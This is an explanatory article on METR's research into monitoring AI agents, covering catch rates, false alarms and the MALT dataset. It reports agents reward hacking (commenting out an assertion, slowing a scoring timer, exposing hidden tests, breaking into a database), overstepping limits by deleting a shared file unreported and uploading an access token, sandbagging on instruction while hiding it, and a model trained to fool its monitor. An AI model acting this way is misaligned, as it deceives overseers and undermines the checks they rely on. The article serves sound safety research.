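# Monitoring advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour: the research problem and METR's approach

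## What it means to monitor an AI system, and what METR does

Monitoring an AI system means examining what the system does, and where possible how it reasons, to detect actions that nobody intended. It matters most for agents, AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent can edit files, run programs and contact other computers without a person approving each step, so the people responsible for it need some other way to find out what it did. Monitoring gets harder as agents take on work that the people and programs watching them could not do themselves. METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is one of the organisations studying this problem. It is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses the risks in how companies develop them.

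### An example

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found a simple case in its own test records in 2025. CAISI had run five models on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source software libraries. The model has to repair each bug, and a program scores the repair by running tests. One bug involved an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition does not hold. The assertion sometimes failed because certain keys and values overlapped, and the bug description suggested adding code to remove the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini instead turned the assertion into a comment, so that the computer skipped it. The submission passed the tests, though the duplicates were still there.

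CAISI learned of this because other AI models had read the transcript, the record of a single agent run with its messages, tool calls and outputs. A monitor is a system that reads transcripts and scores how suspicious they are. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how this one worked. Each reviewing model received the transcript, the run's score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. For each kind of cheating that applied, the reviewer returned a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the messages a person should check. CAISI averaged the confidence scores of three reviewers and reported the runs that averaged 5 or more. Marking a run in this way as suspicious enough to deserve attention is called flagging it.

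Human reviewers then checked every apparent case of successful cheating and confirmed that o4-mini had passed 5 of the 498 tasks with repairs that satisfied the tests but would have failed in real use. CAISI found no such cases among the other four models, but warned that its reviewers might have missed some.

Some transcripts also contain a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes for itself while working, before it acts or answers. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) use a monitor that reads reasoning and actions together and labels both the whole run and individual steps. The trace can change how a reader interprets a run, for example by revealing sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. For the dataset in METR's *MALT* (2025), researchers told a model to perform like a weaker one, and in its trace the model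 planned to "show some confusion about the results" and make reasoning errors before handing in a doubtful formula. The output alone would have looked like an ordinary failure.

### Watching a system and tracking a risk

"Monitoring" can also refer more broadly to tracking how large the risk from AI development is and whether it is growing. A hospital does both kinds of monitoring when it tracks a patient's heartbeat and the spread of influenza in its city. METR also does both. On its *Careers* page, METR says it aims to develop methods "to track AI risk from loss of control", meaning the risk that AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer stop them. METR uses "monitoring" for reading agents' activity and mostly uses "risk assessment" for the broader judgement.

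The broader judgement draws on the narrower activity. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR took 18 from its own tests and 24 from public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to hide that it had done so. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

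That conclusion covers only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed. An agent that had erased its logs would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue, and METR acknowledges that much more severe cases may have gone undetected or unreported. An estimate of the overall risk based on these cases therefore leaves out whatever the monitors failed to detect.

### Capability tests, training and limits on access

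Monitoring is easy to confuse with the other ways developers can keep an agent from doing harm. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June divided its assessment of AI companies into what agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards in place. Capability tests address the first question, and the second concerns an agent's propensity, meaning what it tends to do. Monitoring is one of the safeguards in the third, and its purpose is to catch harmful attempts.

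A capability test shows roughly the most a model can do under favourable conditions, not what it has done in use on a company's servers. Testers also need monitoring to interpret their own results, because models cheat. Cheating, or reward hacking, means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model put code in its trial submissions that exposed a task's hidden tests. METR could not say how capable the model was without first deciding which of its successes were real. Its estimate of the length of task the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure.

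Training changes a model to make it less inclined to misbehave, while monitoring reports on the model without changing it. The two can work against each other. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning trace reveals a bad intention, the model may learn to leave the intention out of the trace, where a monitor could have found it. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found the model's open cheating mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and thought a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more concerning. METR reasoned that a company able to notice cheating would probably notice systematic power-seeking as well. This inference assumes that a model would seek power as clumsily as it cheated, and METR expected that assumption to weaken as training continued.

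Limits on access can prevent misbehaviour by removing the opportunity for it. CAISI had allowed its agents to use the internet during coding tests to install software packages. OpenAI's o3 used this access to look up later versions of the libraries it was supposed to repair, which already contained the fix. After the monitor revealed this, CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline. Agents have legitimate reasons to go online during its cybersecurity tests, so there it chose to allow only package installation and a list of approved sites. A restriction can block useful work, and it stops only the behaviour its designers anticipated. Monitoring can detect other behaviour too, but often only after it has happened.

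### What "superhuman" means here

An ability is superhuman relative to particular people and a particular task. Pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for half a century, but they can't do anything else. AI models are far more general, but their abilities are also uneven, and in different ways from people's. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, told Daniel Filan in a 2024 interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that medical and legal exams predict fairly well how good a person will be at the job, but much less well how good a model will be. She also suspected that models were already "very superhuman" in a number of ways that nobody was putting to use.

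The range of tasks AI systems can do keeps growing. METR's About page lists things they will probably be able to do at some point, such as running profitable businesses. The list used to include finding and fixing new security flaws in software, but by late 2026 METR had removed that item and added a footnote explaining that AI systems can now do it. Finding and fixing these flaws is specialist work, and most people couldn't tell from a transcript whether an agent doing it had stayed within its instructions.

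In its assessment of models from early 2026, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The same agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. This helps monitoring, because an agent can be a better programmer than everyone who reads its transcripts and still be bad at hiding things from them. Successful monitoring depends mainly on how capable the agent is relative to its monitor at the task at hand, and an agent can outperform its monitor long before it surpasses the best human experts.

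### Three difficulties

A monitor may not understand the work it is checking. Barnes described this problem for people who design tests, explaining that a task only top machine-learning engineers can do is hard to check because such engineers are scarce, and that complex cybersecurity work nobody on the team understands is even harder to check. AI monitors have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI's reviewing models struggled to tell from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, and raised false alarms about legitimate solutions that looked odd. The models became significantly more reliable once CAISI gave them the intended solution to compare against. This remedy requires somebody to have already solved the problem, so it isn't available for new research.

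The right verdict on a run may also be unknown. Measuring how often a monitor errs requires a set of runs for which the truth is known, and METR was using AI monitors in its evaluations before it built MALT to provide such a set. Contractors and staff read 2,690 transcripts and sorted them into 1,014 benign runs and 1,676 that showed some behaviour of concern. METR added another 8,229 runs that it presumed were benign, and it expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong.

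Even careful reading of a transcript is not always enough to classify an agent's behaviour. In one run, the agent reported that it could not reach the required accuracy and stopped with about half of its text budget unused. METR could class this as giving up early because other models and people had shown that the task was feasible. If nobody had completed the task, the same decision to stop might have seemed sensible. METR also searched its existing runs for natural examples of sandbagging and found none, so it had to create them by instructing models to underperform. METR thinks some sandbagging leaves no sign in a transcript.

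The volume of material is another difficulty. UK AISI's safety tests generate thousands of transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long, according to its study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which covered 6,390 of them. Reading only a sample is likely to miss rare behaviour. o4-mini made 5 bad repairs in 498 tasks, so a person who opened 20 of those transcripts at random would have had a little under one chance in five of seeing any. CAISI judged that it could not read everything by hand, so it used AI reviewers and had people check what they flagged. This makes the volume manageable, but people no longer see the runs that the AI reviewers don't flag, so the reviewers' error rates become important.

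### METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its published evaluations, which go back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would leave the Alignment Research Center, and on 4 December it became a standalone nonprofit and took its present name. Barnes had previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

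Donations pay for nearly all of METR's work. Its first funding on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. In August 2026, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. The UK AI Security Institute is among its supporters, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which would otherwise be a considerable expense.

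METR also depends on the companies for access, sometimes on restrictive terms. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, and it cautions readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In its first years, METR mostly measured capabilities. Barnes told Filan that METR wanted to run whichever evaluation mattered most to the argument that AI systems were safe, and that for the models of 2024 this argument depended mainly on what they were unable to do. She expected that evaluations of control or alignment might matter more later. METR also helped develop the idea that a company should tie its safeguards to the measured abilities of its models, and many developers have since adopted such policies.

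METR turned to monitoring in 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August lists the monitoring of reasoning traces under the heading "New research area". METR had used an AI model to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of cheating and helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. That November, in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR ran a monitor over 385 test runs. The monitor flagged 27. METR's staff read those runs, judged 14 to be real cheating, and rescored the 14 as failures.

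By the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, monitoring had become one of its three main workstreams, alongside capabilities and risk assessment. The stated aim was to "establish scaling laws for the effectiveness of automated monitors". In machine learning, a scaling law is a relationship, found by experiment, between a model's performance and quantities such as its size or the computing power used to train it. Developers use these laws to predict how a larger model will perform before they build it. A scaling law for monitors would relate the chance of catching an agent to the abilities of both the agent and the monitor. METR hopes to use it to learn how much weaker, and therefore cheaper, a monitor can safely be than the model it watches.

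In the experiments behind this aim, an agent has a secret task to carry out alongside an ordinary software task, while another model reads the transcript and tries to tell whether the agent is doing anything besides the ordinary task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February presents them as evidence about which safeguards are necessary and how cheaply developers can provide them. In the early results, more capable models were better monitors but also better at evading monitors, so one number for a model's strength would not be enough. In a separate experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) directly against a monitor with perhaps 200 billion, and the smaller model learned to fool it.

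## Catch rates, false alarms and rare events

### From a score to a decision

A monitor usually returns a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score justifies a flag. In METR's experiments on agents with a secret side task, the monitors gave each transcript a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the agent was pursuing such a task. METR ran the agents on the ordinary tasks alone and set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of these runs, rather than simply setting it at 0.5. It then applied the same threshold to the runs with a side task and counted how many the monitor flagged.

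The false positive rate, which METR fixed in advance at 5%, is the share of innocent runs that the monitor flags. The catch rate is the share it flags among runs that contain the unwanted behaviour. Neither figure means much alone, since a monitor that flagged every run would have a catch rate of 100%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run tends to raise both rates.

A threshold chosen this way can be low. For one pairing of agent and monitor it was 0.12, so the monitor could flag a run that it had rated as very probably innocent. A flag means only that the run scored higher than about 95% of innocent runs. Some monitors tend to give higher scores than others, and METR calculated a separate threshold for each pairing.

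The innocent runs need to match the others in everything except the behaviour in question. METR used the same agents and the same set of ordinary tasks for both. If the innocent runs had come from a different model or from shorter tasks, a monitor could have scored well by using run length or small habits in how the agent typed commands, without recognising any misbehaviour. Some differences are hard to remove; for example, an agent with two jobs will often take more steps than an agent with one.

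The runs presumed benign must also be free of misbehaviour. An agent with no secret instructions may still cheat, or use a password it happened to find. METR expects that 6% of the presumed benign runs in MALT are mislabelled. A similar error rate would matter if the threshold were set to flag 5% of the presumed benign runs. A perfect monitor would give the mislabelled runs its highest scores, so the threshold would fall among them. The monitor would raise no false alarms, but it would miss milder cases of the same misbehaviour in other runs.

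### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the runs in which an agent cheats and 5% of the runs in which it doesn't. How much to trust a flag depends on the base rate, which is how often agents cheat.

Base rates for cheating vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case that Gray Swan counts as cheating, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

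The table shows how the assumed monitor would perform on 100,000 runs at each of these rates, at the 8.0% Gray Swan measured for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and at a much lower rate for rare, serious behaviour.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Runs containing it | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 62,800 | 50,240 | 12,560 | 1,860 | 96% |
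| 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 8,000 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 4,600 | 58% |
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 800 | 640 | 160 | 4,960 | 11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 0.02% |

The monitor is equally good in every row. As the behaviour becomes rarer, the number of correct flags shrinks while the number of false alarms approaches 5,000. When the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 runs, the monitor raises 5,000 false alarms and has less than one expected catch.

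The calculation is easier with odds. A run with cheating is 16 times as likely to be flagged as a run without it (80% against 5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of cheating by 16. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the odds are 1 to 124 before a flag and 16 to 124 after one, which is a probability of 11%. This monitor's flags are right more often than wrong only if cheating occurs in more than 1 run in 17.

The base rates are uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The share of the assumed monitor's flags that are correct would be 16% at the bottom of that range and 58% at the top. An average over 25 test scenarios may also differ a lot from the rate in a particular company's daily work.

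Estimating how often a behaviour occurs from a monitor's flags is harder still. If a monitor with catch rate c and false positive rate f flags a share q of all runs, the behaviour's frequency is (q − f)/(c − f). With GPT-6.2 Astra, the assumed monitor would flag 5.6% of runs, and the formula correctly gives 0.8%. But an error of half a percentage point in the false positive rate, in either direction, makes the estimate useless. If the rate were really 4.5% instead of the assumed 5%, the same flags would imply that the model cheats in 1.5% of runs, and if it were 5.5%, in only 0.1%.

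Having people check the flags, as CAISI did, avoids this problem but doesn't recover the missed cases. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false positives, and tested it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the cheating rates the monitor detected as lower bounds.

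### How many innocent runs a threshold needs

METR chose a false positive rate of 5% because it is fairly low but does not require a very large number of innocent runs. Even so, METR found its thresholds noisy. With 120 innocent runs, only about six score above a 5% threshold, so those six largely determine where it falls. Another 120 runs might include a few more odd-looking ones, or a few fewer. A threshold set on a sample this small could easily have a true false positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 9%, which would mean about 2,000 to 9,000 false alarms in 100,000 mostly innocent runs.

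The noise also affects the catch rate. METR estimated the size of this effect by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the collected runs, allowing repeats, and redoing the calculation on each sample. When the threshold stayed fixed, the 95% confidence intervals were at most about 10 percentage points wide. When METR also recalculated the threshold for each sample, some intervals grew to about 50 points. This can happen when many runs score close to the threshold, because a small shift in the threshold then changes whether they are all flagged.

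A stricter threshold requires many more innocent runs. A tester needs about 6,000 for six of them to score above a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate. A tester with only 120 could set the threshold above the highest innocent score, so that the monitor flagged none of them. But a monitor with a true false positive rate of 2.5% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 120 innocent runs. The tester therefore could not confidently rule out a rate just below 2.5%, which would mean nearly 2,500 false alarms in 100,000 innocent runs.

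For the behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs, half of the flags would be correct only if the false positive rate fell to an unrealistic 0.0008% while the catch rate stayed at 80%. It would take 750,000 innocent runs to get six above that threshold. If the runs came from ordinary use, seven or eight would probably contain the behaviour the monitor is supposed to detect, more than the six used to set the threshold.

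### The cost of review

If a person needs 15 minutes to check a transcript, 5,000 false alarms take 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks. Developers with heavy traffic therefore need false positive rates far below 5%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for the coding agents its own staff use covered tens of millions of runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, which went to safety and security staff, and many of those alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests of the system. Even if there were only ten million runs, that is one alert for every 10,000 runs, whereas a 5% false positive rate would have produced about 500,000 alerts.

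Monitoring takes less computation if a quick check covers everything and a more intensive check covers only what the first one flags. Anthropic does this in auto mode, a setting of its coding agent Claude Code in which AI models, rather than the user, approve or block the agent's actions. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a fast filter errs on the side of blocking, and a slower model reasons about only the actions that the filter flags.

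gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's error rates before and after the slower check. On 10,000 actions from real use, the filter alone had a false positive rate of 8.5%, and the full system 0.4%. That cuts the number of false alarms from about 850 to about 40. The price was more misses. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. Misses can only increase in a system like this, because the slower model can clear an action that the filter flagged but never sees one that the filter let through. The 17% is also a rough figure. It amounts to about nine actions out of 52, which is compatible with a true miss rate of anything from about 9% to 30%.

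These rates apply to single actions, whereas METR's apply to whole runs, so the two aren't interchangeable. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being flagged, a run of 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of being flagged at least once.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

Auto mode checks an action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed runs afterwards, though AINews says OpenAI hopes to eventually block actions in real time. Checking beforehand matters most when the damage is fast or permanent. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents took more initiative than the user intended. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A reviewer who reads about this an hour later can cancel the token, but can't undo anything somebody has already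 done with it.

A reviewer who checks the work later can see the whole transcript, including later steps that may show a seemingly harmless action in a different light. The reviewer also has time to use a slower monitor or ask a colleague. A false alarm at this stage takes some minutes of the reviewer's time, whereas a mistaken block interrupts the agent's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says that after a block the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

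Blocking an action also lets the agent try again. If every harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded would be 43%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An agent that repeats the same command will probably be blocked again, while one that rewords it may succeed more often than it would if attempts were independent.

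The usual alternative to automatic blocking is to have a person approve each action, but people aren't very good at this either. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, because people asked to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention. Anthropic compared the two in several ways, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and found auto mode at least as good as manual review on every measure. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

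### What silence proves

To interpret a result in which a monitor finds nothing, let p be the fraction of runs that contain the behaviour, c the catch rate and n the number of runs. The probability that a run contains the behaviour and the monitor detects it is cp. If the runs are independent, the probability of no detections is (1 − cp)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the frequency p is the value at which the monitor would have had only a 5% chance of catching nothing. Setting (1 − cp)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − cp) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When cp is small, ln(1 − cp) is close to −cp, so cpn is about 3 and the upper bound on p is about 3/(cn).

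For 10,000 runs and a catch rate of 80%, the bound is 3/8,000, or 0.0375%, so the behaviour could still occur about once in every 2,700 runs. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 375,000 runs without an alarm.

"Silence" here means that no detection survived checking. A monitor with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 500 of 10,000 innocent runs, and a reviewer would have to read and rule out each one. The catch rate in the formula, c, therefore has to account for real cases missed by the reviewer as well as by the monitor. If reviewers recognise only 90% of the real cases flagged, c falls from 0.8 to 0.72 and the bound rises to 0.042%.

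The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Detection did not reliably stop the spread, since 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

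In the extreme case, either every agent in a network cheats or none does. Ten thousand runs would then amount to about 39 independent observations, one for each network of 256 agents. The monitor would almost certainly notice a network in which every agent cheated. But finding no cheating in 39 networks would only rule out a cheating rate above about 7% of networks, a bound some 200 times weaker than the one for independent runs. Agents that never communicate can raise a similar problem if they all receive the same task, because repeating one task 10,000 times reveals little about how a model behaves on others.

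The assumption about the catch rate is harder to defend. Testers measure it on cases they have collected or invented, and real cases may look different. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of auto mode on 128 new scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as restarting a service or clearing out old files. The scenarios varied in how specific the instructions were, how risky the task was and how much damage a mistake could do. They produced 253 actions, which Claude Opus judged with some human checking. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked, or 81%, compared with the 17% Anthropic had measured. It also blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions, compared with Anthropic's figure of 0.4%.

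Part of the gap comes from actions that the AI classifier never examined, because auto mode lets some kinds of action through under simpler rules. BestHub reports a miss rate of 70.3% among the 160 actions that reached the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses happened before that stage, so a better classifier would not have caught them. With a catch rate of 19% instead of 80%, the bound from 10,000 silent runs rises from 0.0375% to 0.16%.

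An average catch rate can also hide a kind of behaviour that the monitor never detects. Suppose a test set contains five kinds of sabotage in equal numbers, and the monitor always catches four of them but never the fifth. Its catch rate is 80%, but even a long period without alarms is no evidence about how often the fifth kind occurs. The misses in METR's experiments were similarly uneven. GPT-5 as a monitor caught nearly every agent that completed one of the longer, more conspicuous side tasks, but mostly failed when the agent could do the work in its hidden reasoning and only had to write down a short answer.

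In five months of large-scale use, OpenAI's internal monitor raised no alert at its highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model deliberately pursues its own hidden aims. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported as a concern, and others that they had not. This is good evidence about how well the monitor catches misbehaviour that employees notice. But a scheming model would try to avoid both the employees' notice and the monitor's, so the catch rate for scheming could be much lower, and nobody can measure it directly without confirmed cases. If the catch rate were 80%, ten million independent runs without an alert would put the upper limit on scheming at about one run in 2.7 million. If it were 1%, the limit would be about one in 33,000.

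## Telling misbehaviour from mistakes in test records

A monitor's measured catch rate is only as reliable as the labels on the test runs. Often the label depends only on what the agent did. If an agent deleted a file it was told to keep, the transcript contains the command. Other labels depend on why the agent acted, and the transcript may not show that. This makes it harder both to test a monitor and to decide whether a model's test score reflects what the model can do.

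### Defining reward hacking and sandbagging

Reward hacking makes a model look more capable than it is, while sandbagging makes it look less capable. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR defined cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. A reviewer can apply this definition by comparing the agent's actions with the task's rules, without deciding whether the agent knew it was breaking them.

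Some cases are easy to recognise as misbehaviour. In one task in METR's MALT dataset, an agent had to speed up a script that trains a language model. The agent skipped the training and put a link to the reference model where its own trained model belonged. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation.

Other cases are harder to judge, because few tasks list everything they disallow. An agent in another MALT run tried to break a cipher by testing all 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit key. A sensible codebreaker might do the same with so few values, but the agent might also have avoided the skill the task was meant to test. METR gave brute-forced and hard-coded solutions separate labels so that other researchers could decide whether to count them as cheating.

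Sandbagging is harder to label because it is deliberate by definition. For example, an agent decoding a password by combining each character with its position in the text might count positions from 1 instead of 0. Programmers often make this mistake by accident, but one agent in MALT listed it in its reasoning trace as a way to sabotage the task. An honest agent and a sandbagging one could run the same commands and submit the same wrong password.

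An agent that is willing to sandbag can still give a correct answer. METR had told one agent to sabotage evaluations but not training tasks. When the agent had to build a simple web server, it decided that this was probably a training task and planned to do the work properly. Without the reasoning trace, a reviewer would have seen no sign that the agent was willing to sabotage evaluations.

### Whether a transcript can show intent

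These cases suggest that whether a series of actions counts as sandbagging depends on how the actions relate to the agent's abilities and aims. A wrong answer is an honest failure if the model could do no better, but sandbagging if it could have answered correctly and chose not to. A transcript can therefore include every action and still leave out most of what a reader would need to know about the agent. The missing evidence may have to come from other runs, such as those where the same model solved similar problems.

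A reasoning trace sometimes shows the agent's motive, which makes it difficult to build harder tests for a monitor. For example, an agent might find a function that passes commands to a database without checking them, write that this is a chance to escape its restrictions, and then use the function. Most readers would call that deliberate. To make the case harder, a tester might delete the remark about escaping, but the remaining transcript would show a common security mistake. If the monitor doesn't flag this version, it may have missed sabotage, or it may have been right to pass what looks like an accident. Searching for transcripts that the monitor doesn't flag will therefore tend to turn up transcripts that people can't label either.

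Testers can avoid having to interpret an agent's motives by labelling outcomes instead. In METR's side-task experiments, METR had assigned the secret task, so it could check whether the agent completed it. The same approach works for visible harm, such as a copy of a secret file on an outside server. It doesn't work for sandbagging, where the outcome is a failed task whether or not the agent failed on purpose.

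The opposing view is that many transcripts are clear enough to distinguish misbehaviour from mistakes. An agent that edits the program that scores it, instead of improving its own work, is unlikely to be making an innocent mistake. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR concluded that AI systems caught cheating in its evaluations knew that users did not want this and cheated anyway.

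Both views can be right. Clear cases are common enough to be worth collecting, and a monitor that fails on them needs fixing. But a monitor's success on clear cases is weak evidence that it will succeed on unclear ones, and a model that was good at sandbagging would produce mostly unclear cases.

### How METR built MALT

In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. Most of the tasks come from HCAST and RE-Bench, METR's own collections for measuring models' abilities. METR published the 7,179 transcripts whose tasks were already public. It withheld the rest to keep the tasks out of future models' training data and to have cases that no monitor's developer had seen.

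| Part of the dataset | Runs | How METR labelled them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural misbehaviour or other notable behaviour | 171 | Found by searching, then reviewed by people |
| Misbehaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | Instructed the agent to misbehave, then had people review the run |
| Innocent | 1,014 | Had people review the run |
| Presumed innocent | 8,229 | No human review; METR expects 6% of the labels to be wrong |

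To find natural examples, METR looked for runs with surprising scores, used AI models to classify transcripts, and searched for words such as "cheating", "exploit", "hack" and "METR". People then read each apparent case of reward hacking. The search produced 103 runs with reward hacking, 32 in which the agent gave up with plenty of resources left, 15 in which it reasoned about the task itself (for instance, about whether it was a test), and 34 with other behaviours, including hard-coded answers. Some runs have several labels, so these figures add up to more than the total of 171 runs.

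The numbers are a poor guide to how often models misbehave, because METR searched for unusual runs. They also leave out any cheating the search missed. A run in which the model cheated but got an ordinary score and used none of the keywords had a good chance of being presumed innocent.

For examples of sandbagging, METR had to rely on runs in which it instructed agents to sandbag. It told some to imitate a weaker model, some to refuse tasks on particular subjects, and others to keep "investigating" without ever submitting the answer. It also told the agents not to reveal in their code or messages that they were sandbagging. METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all of these runs because Anthropic let outside users see the model's full reasoning trace, and because the model followed the instructions more consistently than DeepSeek-R1 or Alibaba's Qwen models.

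The prompted agents often wrote in their traces that they were "supposed to" sabotage the task, which would have made the sabotage trivial for a monitor to detect. METR used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to remove these references. In one trace it changed "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task" and left the rest as it was. METR put the innocent runs through the same process so that a monitor couldn't identify sandbagging by noticing signs of editing. METR then checked a hundred runs and found no wrong edits.

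### How monitors scored on MALT

METR gave each monitor the transcript in pieces and repeated the first five messages with every piece to keep the task in context. The monitor returned a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a reason. METR measured performance only on the runs that people had reviewed.

One of its measures was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

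With a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because its staff had time to check about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The threshold is more stable than the ones in its side-task experiments because about 51 of the 1,014 innocent runs scored above it. But the 87% could be off by six or seven percentage points by chance, since there were only about 100 examples of reward hacking.

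For METR's main results, the monitors had to tell bad runs from innocent ones, but not one kind of odd behaviour from another. A monitor looking for reward hacking never had to decide whether an agent that gave up early had cheated. Real test records contain all of these behaviours, so some additional confusion between them is likely.

Some of the monitor's misses were surprising. In one run, the agent had to make a program faster, and it slowed the clock that the scoring program used to a thousandth of normal speed. Ten seconds of computing would have looked like a hundredth of a second. A comment in the agent's code called this a "performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0. Its explanation praised the agent's legitimate improvements and specifically stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

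Monitors also gave mostly extreme scores, which makes a threshold hard to adjust. For example, if 3% of innocent runs scored 10 and the rest scored 0, a tester could choose a false positive rate of 3% or 100%, but nothing in between. GPT-5, the best monitor, used the middle of the scale more than the others did.

METR put little effort into improving these results. It used the same instructions for every monitor without refining them, and suspects this is why the monitors based on Claude did rather poorly. Better instructions or additional training might therefore raise the catch rates, though a more deceptive agent could lower them.

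### Whether prompted misbehaviour resembles the natural kind

The 87% and the 78% are based on very different kinds of examples. METR tried prompting models to hack their rewards, but this did not work well, so the reward hacking examples are mainly natural ones from several models. The sandbagging examples are mostly prompted and come mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Good performance on them therefore mainly shows that a monitor can recognise how that model sandbags when asked to.

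When an agent sandbags on request, its edited trace reads as if it wanted to sabotage, but it did so only because METR asked. The labels are reliable because METR knows what it told the agent to do. However, the transcripts show what a cooperative model thinks sandbagging looks like. A model with its own motive might sandbag differently, for instance by never writing the plan down.

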